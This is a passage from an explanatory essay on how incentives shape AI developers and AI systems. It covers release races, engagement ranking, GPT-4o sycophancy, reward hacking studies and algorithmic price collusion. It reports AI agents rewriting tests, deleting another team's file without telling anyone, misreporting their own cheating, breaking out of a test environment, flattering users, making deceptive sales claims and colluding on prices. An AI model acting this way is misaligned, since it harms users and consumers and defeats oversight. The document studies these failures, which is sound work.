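In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) later used static analysis on about 900 versions of engine software and found a likely cheat in more than 400. But they already knew what to look for. The documentation gave the function an innocent name, "acoustic condition", and the values that matched it to the official test were stored in tables of settings, separate from the program's instructions. An inspector who read only the instructions would have seen a switch with many possible uses. The law also let manufacturers reduce emissions controls in some conditions to protect the engine, so the inspector would have had to judge what the switch was for.

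A proof would have needed the right property. Write u for the state of the engine, w for the position of the steering wheel, and c(u, w) for the setting of the emissions controls. An inspector could require that for every u, w and w′:

c(u, w) = c(u, w′)

This requirement forbids using the steering wheel to detect a test. Software could still recognise the test from the schedule of speeds, and an engine controller has legitimate uses for the speed. The requirement would therefore have to specify which of those uses are allowed, and a regulator would have to see both the program and its settings.

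Few people with a reason to inspect Volkswagen's emissions software had access to it. Volkswagen had the code but also had a strong reason to keep quiet. Buyers had little reason to look, because they got a powerful, economical car and the exhaust mostly harmed other people. *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett et al., 2015) estimated that the excess pollution would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. The EPA had a reason to look but relied mainly on laboratory tests. In July 2015 it opposed a copyright exemption that would have let owners examine their cars' software, because it feared that they would tamper with the engines.

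The evidence that led to Volkswagen's exposure came from researchers at West Virginia University who never saw the code. Working for a non-profit organisation, they put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 5 to 35.

### The release race between AI developers

Volkswagen hid its fault, but a company may also rationally sell a product that everyone knows is unfinished. Anderson points out that software markets often reward whoever arrives first, because customers attract more customers and find it hard to switch later. The result is the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". This explanation fits AI developers less well, because customers can switch between AI models more easily than between operating systems. But AI developers have another reason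 to hurry, which is that they can use their latest model to help build the next one.

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each built a powerful model. Each can wait for more safety tests or release early. If both wait, the result is zero for everyone. If only one releases early, it gains 6 from its lead and its competitor loses 6. Every early release also creates a risk, counted as a loss of 2 for the developer that releases, 1 for its competitor (through lost public trust, for instance) and 10 for everyone else. In each cell, A's result comes before B's.

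| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −7, 4 |
| A releases early | 4, −7 | −3, −3 |

A does better by releasing early whether B waits (4 instead of 0) or releases early (−3 instead of −7). The same holds for B, so both release early and each ends up with −3, although each would have done better if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone else loses 20, which isn't in the table because neither company bears that loss.

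If a company gains g from a lead and loses c by releasing early, releasing early is its better choice whenever g > c, whatever the other company does. The numbers here are invented, and real developers can't observe theirs precisely. A developer that believed its model might well ruin the company would have c above g and would wait even if its competitor didn't. So people who disagree about how dangerous the models are also disagree about whether the companies are in this game.

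People inside the companies describe their situation in similar terms. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

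Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. It would also require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause. In the game, the power to block training would raise c, and the waiting period would lower g because a lead would take longer to grow.

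When companies that don't slow down alone support a binding rule, they act as the game predicts. This is weak evidence for the game, however, because public statements are easy to make and a company with other motives could make the same one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that they benefit instead. Established developers could gain from such a law if it imposed costs that they could afford and new competitors could not.

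Sacks's charge and the prisoner's dilemma explanation can both be true, since a rule can reduce a real danger and also protect the companies that asked for it. The rule's details would show how much it did of each. Duties that apply only to the most powerful models fall mainly on the leading companies, but they could also discourage a smaller company from catching up. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed agreed limits on capability, which raise the same question.

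David Rubenstein argued in the online journal Just Security in November 2026 that the race is not inevitable. The game is consistent with that, because its outcome depends on payoffs that laws and customers can change. If a developer had to pay for the harm its release causes others, its payoff from releasing alone would be 6 − 2 − 10 = −6, and both companies would wait. Liability of this kind made American banks careful with cash machines. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

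Even without a new law, the companies might cooperate if they expect to face the same choice many times. Suppose each waits as long as the other does, and releases early in every later round once the other has broken the pattern. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. Breaking the pattern brings 4 now and −3 in every round after that, so waiting is at least as good when:

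4 − 3δ/(1 − δ) ≤ 0, which simplifies to δ ≥ 4/7

A company therefore does best to keep waiting if it gives the next round at least 57% of the weight of the present one. Each company must also be able to see whether the other has waited, which is harder when a developer uses a new model internally before releasing it. The calculation holds only if there will be a next round on roughly equal terms. If one early release could give a developer a lead that its competitor can never close, the threat of retaliation no longer deters the developer.

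## AI systems that succeed at an objective that harms their users

The payoffs that affect when competing developers release a model can also affect how the model behaves. Developers train models, and platforms rank posts, by maximising a numerical score, often one connected to what earns them money. A system can then score very high while serving its users badly.

### How a business goal becomes an objective

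A social media company that depends on advertising wants people to keep using its service. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too general for deciding which post to show to which user at a given moment. The company therefore replaces it with things it can predict for each post. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In simplified form, each post gets a score:

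score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement, and each w is the weight the company gives it. Twitter, now called X, has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a pleasant post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while an irritating one has a 1% chance of each. With weights of 1 and 27, the pleasant post scores 0.127 and the irritating one 0.28, so the user sees the irritating one first.

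When the company replaces "keep people entertained" with "make people react", the objective no longer includes the user's welfare. The score doesn't measure whether someone was glad to have seen a post, and a post that annoys people scores lower only if they engage with it less.

A well-known health algorithm had a similar gap between its objective and patients' needs. American hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for extra care, giving priority to those with the highest predicted medical costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that qualified a patient automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White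 patients 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of cost and health, their measure of the bias fell by 84%.

### Engagement ranking and what users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether people want the posts that engagement ranking selects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and, for comparison, the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

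The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers varied among the most recent tweets. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
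| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it succeeded at its objective. But the political tweets it chose suited users less well than the latest ones did. The harm was modest, and across all tweets people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection.

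Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The study looked at each feed only once, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation.

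A later audit suggests why people might get posts they dislike. In autumn 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), the match was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values the algorithm promoted. The posts people liked and shared fitted their values well. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted slightly with their values.

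People often reply to argue, so an algorithm that weights replies heavily could show them more of what they object to. The researchers have not tested this explanation with an experiment that could establish cause. In their replication, the algorithm's choices again conflicted with Democrats' values but slightly matched Republicans' values.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots can learn from users' reactions too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which an AI model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example through flattery. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

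OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the company's software rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, which measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this account of the update:

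1. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give.
2. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy.
3. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like the model.
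4. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly identified sycophancy in these tests.
5. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and released the update on 24 and 25 April.
6. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

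OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, flattery earns more reward when:

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w, which simplifies to w > 1/3

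Training still favours the honest answer at a weight of 0.3, but at 0.4 it favours the flattering one, even though the main signal ranks the honest answer higher.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to earn those ratings would tend to do well whether or not it had become more useful. The testers judged the model in another way, and their doubts were the best warning available. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

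In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if flattery eventually disappoints people, but less if they keep enjoying it. Both posts are the company's own account, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal.

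### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of training for approval. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model played the audience of twenty people, who each chose the better of two messages. The simpler of two training methods taught the models to imitate the winning messages, and the other also taught them to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for harmful content.

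The effect varied across four results from the second method. An untrained model's expected win rate against itself is 50%.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
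| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

El and Zou's data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that competition for an audience consistently makes models less honest and safe. The increase in disinformation from Qwen on social media is large and held up each time they repeated the check. The 14% relative increase in misrepresentation from Llama, which the paper's summary highlights, amounts to about three more pitches with misrepresentation out of 1,024. In two of the three runs of that check, the trained and untrained models had the same rate. The summary also pairs that 14% with a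 sales gain from the other training method, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by personal biographies. The trained models won at least as often on average. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again increased, by averages of 18% and 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval can therefore increase deception, depending on the model and on what the audience rewards. The simulated customers also never buy the product, so they can't discover that the watch case isn't silicone.

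### Incentives during training and incentives in use

In these experiments, and in the GPT-4o update, the incentive acted during training and changed the model's weights. An incentive can also act while people use a model whose weights stay the same. Write θ for the weights and c for the instructions that the operator, the company offering the service, adds to each conversation. Then:

- in training, the developer adjusts θ to increase the average reward
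- in use, the answer is f(θ, c, question)

A training reward continues to affect behaviour after the developer stops using it, because it has changed the weights θ. Removing its effects takes more training or a return to earlier weights, as with GPT-4o, although a better system prompt can reduce the harm in the meantime. Researchers may also be able to find the trained-in objective by studying the weights. An operator's instruction affects behaviour only while it is in the context c. It leaves no trace in the weights, and the operator can add or delete it in a minute.

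Suppose a travel website tells its chatbot to recommend a sponsor's flights whenever they suit the customer's dates. A customer asks for a flight and gets the sponsor's at $420, when another airline offers the same journey for $300. The sponsor pays the website k for each booking, and a customer follows the recommendation with probability q. With probability d the customer notices the bias and leaves, which costs the website future income v. Favouring the sponsor pays when:

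q · k > d · v

If half of customers follow the recommendation and the sponsor pays $30, the website earns an average of $15 per recommendation. If 2% of customers notice the sponsor's influence and each would have brought in another $200, the website loses an average of $4 per recommendation. This calculation leaves out the extra $120 the customer pays. A clear label would reduce the share of customers who follow the recommendation, because some would look for a cheaper flight. Without a label, few customers notice the sponsor's influence, since they rarely see what the chatbot would have recommended otherwise.

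OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they would not influence its answers. Whether a company keeps such a promise depends on the instructions it gives the model and on its other software, as well as on the model's weights. One related measurement is the benchmark for dark patterns (designs that manipulate users) in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on this benchmark. But a model can manipulate people without any sponsor, so a general score like this is a poor guide to how much a paid instruction would change a recommendation.

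### Cheating on tasks

AI agents sometimes pass a check without doing the work the check was meant to measure, which developers call reward hacking. For example, if training rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, the agent can earn the same reward by rewriting the tests as by fixing the program, often with less effort. Training that doesn't detect this cheating makes the agent more likely to do it again.

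When an AI system succeeds at an objective that harms its users, they get work that only looks finished or suffer some other damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of Gray Swan's tests, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

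Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

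The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. They also have a commercial reason to do so, because a business that pays for an agent's work may notice when the work is bad. That incentive may be weaker for flattery, because the customer may enjoy it. A low score does not rule out cheating on other tasks, particularly if a model can recognise a test.

Some leading models have attempted to cheat at higher rates on difficult cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (across 475 runs). Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable way to detect cheating, because AISI found that they described their own attempts as wrong less than half the time.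 In some cases, this may be because they had misunderstood the rules.

An AI system's pursuit of an objective can have consequences beyond the task. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also cites Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

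Instructions also affect how often a trained model cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. When the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a warning increased cheating in four models. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. Operators can therefore use instructions to suppress much of a model's trained tendency to cheat, but they can't rely on instructions to remove it.

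Instructions can encourage cheating too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, 33% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat succeed cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. These differences come from what the agents read during use, so testing the same model under other conditions could easily miss them.

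### Whether these are all wrong specifications

One could object that these failures are wrong specifications that can be explained without a theory of incentives. The health algorithm should have predicted illness, Twitter should have ranked tweets by what people wanted to see, and a coding agent should earn no reward for changing its tests. Each of these corrections is a fuller statement of how the system itself should behave, and a specification is wrong when it needs such a correction.

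The objection is right for some of these cases. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company had rewarded something it did not want, and it withdrew the update within days of seeing the result. The manufacturer of the health algorithm helped test a better target. Task cheating usually frustrates the developer as well as the user.

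A specification can also match the operator's wishes and still be bad for the user. The travel website wants its chatbot to favour the sponsor. A programmer could easily make the chatbot always recommend the cheapest suitable flight, but the website would lose money. This is an incentive failure by the test of different payoffs, because if the sponsor stopped paying, the website would have no reason to keep the instruction to favour it, and the harm would end without any change to the model.

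Incentives that act during training are more like those behind the Boeing 737 MAX, because the flaw they leave in the product remains after the incentives are gone. If everyone at OpenAI had stopped caring about thumbs-up ratings on 26 April, GPT-4o would have kept flattering people until someone changed the model or its instructions. A developer that profits from such a flaw has little reason to fix it and may train it into the next version.

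Engagement ranking is harder to classify because it isn't clear what the platforms want. Milli and colleagues note that advertising-funded companies have an incentive to keep people on the platform longer, which may discourage the companies from giving more weight to users' stated preferences. But some companies that used surveys in their rankings found that more users stayed. In another study, moving hostile posts lower in the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. If results like these hold generally, platforms could use a better specification without harming their own interests, and better measurement could persuade them to do so. If they don't hold, platforms will only learn from better measurement how much they would lose by changing the specification.

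The law can make some harms costly to the operator. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the cost of deceptive messages unless a court finds the organisation behind them liable. American consumer law prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a seller whose model falsely describes a watch case as silicone could be held liable. That gives the seller a reason to check the pitches before customers see them. A post that is accurate but makes its readers angry breaks no such law, and the platform can keep earning money from it.

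## Harm from several systems that each pass inspection

Two companies may each run a pricing program that works correctly, while their customers pay far more than they would if the companies competed. Economists call this algorithmic collusion when the programs learn to keep prices high without anyone designing them to. The harm may leave less clear evidence than a false sales pitch does. If a seller's model falsely describes a watch case as silicone, a court can identify the pitch and the model that wrote it.

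### Competitive and collusive prices

Suppose two shops sell similar products that each cost $1 to supply. Every day, each of 100 customers buys from one shop or the other, or buys nothing. The cheaper shop attracts more customers but not all of them, because tastes differ. The figures below come from a standard demand model, with the settings that economists used in two of the best-known experiments on algorithmic collusion.

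| Prices | Units sold | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both shops charge $1.47 | 47 each | $22 each |
| Both shops charge $1.92 | 37 each | $34 each |
| One shop cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92 | 62 and 22 | $41 and $20 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because at that price neither shop can earn more by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is $1.92, which is what a single owner of both shops would charge. At the monopoly price 27 of the 100 customers buy nothing, compared with 6 at the competitive price.

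When both shops charge $1.92, either could earn an extra $7 today by cutting its price to $1.66. But if the other shop responds by charging $1.47 from then on, the cut costs $12 on every later day. Let δ be the weight a shop gives to the next day compared with the present one, as in the game between AI developers. The high price can last when:

7 ≤ 12 · δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 7/19, or about 0.37

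Most shops care about tomorrow almost as much as today, so they easily meet this condition. It is harder for them to reach the high price and convince each other that a cut would bring retaliation. Human sellers often had to talk to do this, and American antitrust law generally requires evidence of an agreement. Companies that keep prices high just by watching each other usually break no law. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) quotes a judge who considered it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for such pricing.

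### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two learning programs in this market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each could choose from 15 prices and kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price, given what both sellers had charged in the previous round. After each round it corrected one estimate:

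new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit + δ · best estimate for the next round)

The number α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The programs first chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

On average, the programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. At that rate, each shop in the example would earn $30 to $33 a day instead of $22. If one program cut its price, the other temporarily cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the programs kept only 16% of the extra profit, and programs with no memory of past prices did little better than competitive ones. Both results suggest that the high prices depended on the programs' ability to punish a price cut.

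In a typical setting, the programs took 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its price once a day, although prices began to rise much earlier. A 2022 re-examination by den Boer and others, cited by Hartline and colleagues, concluded that the simulations were not sufficient evidence that programs of this type systematically learn to collude.

### German petrol stations

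*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

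In an early version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors but did not raise them at stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software and did not change when only one did.

An inspector who read one station's code would have found the same program whether or not the station across the road also used one, but drivers paid more only when both did. The study infers adoption from prices and has no evidence of how the software worked, so it can't show whether the programs punished price cuts as Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

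The safety of each part does not guarantee the safety of the whole. Some properties do carry over. For example, if neither program ever charges more than $2, no customer of either shop pays more than $2. But whether prices are competitive depends on how the programs P₁ and P₂ respond to each other, so it is a property Q(P₁, P₂) of the pair. Separate proofs about P₁ and P₂ may both be valid while Q is false.

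### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without the long training that made Q-learning programs impractical. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing sellers a pricing agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each agent received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or say that the competitor was also a computer program.

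Within 300 rounds the agents reached prices well above the competitive level, and a small change in their instructions made a large difference. The two sellers earned close to monopoly profits when told not to do anything that would undermine profitability. Another version of the instructions mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more, which brought the average price down to about $1.69, still well above the competitive $1.47. Few reviewers would expect either version to raise prices. A third version told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion in theory, but the average price hardly changed.

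The agents' notes partly explain the high prices, since some of them warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected the agents' choices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the agents' plans with one of these warnings. The next price rose by about 4 cents on average. Inserting plans to undercut the competitor lowered it by about as much. Each change was only about 5% of the monopoly markup.

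The agents' retaliation was also mild. When a competitor charged $1 less, an agent using the first version of the instructions charged about 10 cents less in the next round, and an agent using the second version charged only about 2 cents less. When the researchers paired agents using different versions, the one using the second charged less and earned more. So prices may have stayed high partly because the agents did not find that a price cut would earn them more.

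Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports an experiment with three sellers, in which GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and another leading model all kept prices above the competitive level, while most of the smaller open models priced below it.

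Asking the model in advance would not help a shopkeeper much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, it answered that it would not. That may have been true of explicit agreements, but the pricing agents raised prices without making one.

Programs that don't compete with each other can also cause this kind of harm. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and the sellers on them separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. Together the strategies harmed consumers, although the platforms and sellers had no agreement with each other.

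### How well collusion survives outside the laboratory

Sceptics argue that real markets are much less favourable to collusion than these experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested language-model agents with increasing numbers of competitors. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11%, and five by 3%. Mixing language models with Q-learning programs prevented collusion. Prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 rounds because the Q-learning programs could not interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate through prices.

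Differences between companies may also make collusion harder. According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the earlier literature, price signals alone are unlikely to be enough for companies to collude when they disagree about the terms. A low-cost seller and a high-cost one, for example, would probably prefer different prices.

The experiments only partly support this second objection. Calvano and colleagues still found substantial collusion among programs with different costs or demand. Fish and colleagues found high prices when one seller's product was better than the other's. Neither study included the new competitors, changing products and human managers of a real market. The German study did include them, and margins still rose.

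The sceptics' case is strongest for markets with five or more sellers that use different software. It is weaker for two petrol stations on the same road, or for a market where most sellers get their software from one supplier. How likely a pricing program is to contribute to collusion therefore depends partly on how many competitors its user has and what software they run.

### High prices without threats

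Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay high even if neither seller's program contains a threat, meaning a rule that punishes a competitor for cutting its price. An inspector who searches the code only for threats could therefore miss collusion.

Their result relies on regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned with a different choice of prices. A no-regret algorithm is a learning program whose average regret shrinks towards zero, so in the long run it earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. Many ordinary learning methods have this property. In the paper's model, seller A commits to a no-regret algorithm, and seller B then looks for a profitable strategy against it.

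Suppose the product costs nothing to supply, a customer will pay up to $1, and the cheaper seller always gets the sale. Competition should push the price down to almost nothing. But B can choose prices at random between 37 cents and $1, with odds that never change:

probability that B charges at least p = 0.37/p

If A charges p, it makes the sale only when B charges more, which happens with probability 0.37/p. A's average income per customer is therefore about p · 0.37/p, or 37 cents, whatever price it chooses. B can adjust the odds slightly so that A earns the most by charging just under $1, and A's algorithm will learn to charge that price. B then undercuts A 63% of the time and also earns an average of 37 cents per customer. The customer pays 74 cents on average, close to the monopoly price of $1.

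B's program ignores A's prices, so it can't punish A for anything. A's program searches for the most profitable price. The high prices are stable because, for suitable algorithms, neither seller could gain by switching to another program. The theorems guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give numerical evidence that prices reach at least 74% of it. The analysis assumes two sellers and a fixed total demand, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

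It does show that the search for threats can fail even when the inspector reads and understands every line. A's code would look like a standard learning method and B's like a list of odds. The paper also proves that, in this simple market, prices become competitive if both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms. The same program can therefore lead to low prices when A faces one competitor and high prices when it faces another.

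### Auditing prices for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose examining what a pricing program does in use, because a regulator can learn little from a neural network's code and can test only a tiny share of the situations that might arise. They also cite Volkswagen's emissions software as a warning about relying on tests.

Their audit uses a strict form of regret, which compares the seller's prices with the best rule for replacing them, such as "whenever you charged $1.92, charge $1.66 instead". Write pₜ for the price in round t, c for the seller's cost, and xₜ(p) for what the seller would have sold at price p in that round. The profit at that price is uₜ(p) = (p − c) · xₜ(p). Over T rounds, with σ standing for a replacement rule, the regret is:

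R(c) = the largest value, over all rules σ, of (1/T) · Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

When the two shops both charge $1.92, the best rule for each is to charge $1.66, which would have earned it $41 a day instead of $34. Each shop's regret is therefore about $7 a day, compared with zero at the competitive price.

The auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The audit does this in three steps:

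1. The seller's program chooses each price at random, usually favouring the ones it expects to be best. It records the probability of each price, the price it drew and the resulting sales.
2. The auditor gives more weight to sales at rarely used prices. If the program charged $1.66 with a probability of 5%, for example, the auditor multiplies the sales from those rounds by 20 to estimate the total at that price.
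3. The auditor calculates the regret for each plausible cost c. The seller passes if the regret is low enough for at least one of them.

This audit would catch seller B in the market without threats. B often sells for around 50 cents when A is charging almost $1, so B would have earned much more by always charging slightly less than A. B's regret is about 60 cents per customer, and it would still be about 25 cents if B falsely claimed a high cost. A would pass, so the regulator has to audit both sellers. Earlier work cited by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that if both sellers in a two-seller market have vanishing regret of this strict kind, the average price approaches the competitive level, so in this case checking each seller separately is enough.

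The audit can still miss high prices, because the regulator doesn't know a seller's true cost. Suppose one of the shops charging $1.92 pays $1 to supply its product but claims to pay $1.53. At the claimed cost, $1.92 would be its best response to the other shop's price, and its regret would be zero. A rule against charging $1.92 would also punish an honest shop whose costs were that high. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) confirms in experiments that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level. Supplier invoices could narrow the range of plausible costs, but they are evidence from outside the program.

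Hartline and colleagues identify another gap, which is that a seller can pass the audit while ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. They accept both gaps because the law doesn't punish sellers for what a regulator can't establish about their costs or beliefs. The audit also depends on sellers keeping detailed records and varying their prices, which they have little reason to do unless a law requires it. The 2025 refinement makes this easier because the program no longer has to give every possible price some chance of being chosen.

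### RealPage and rules about shared data

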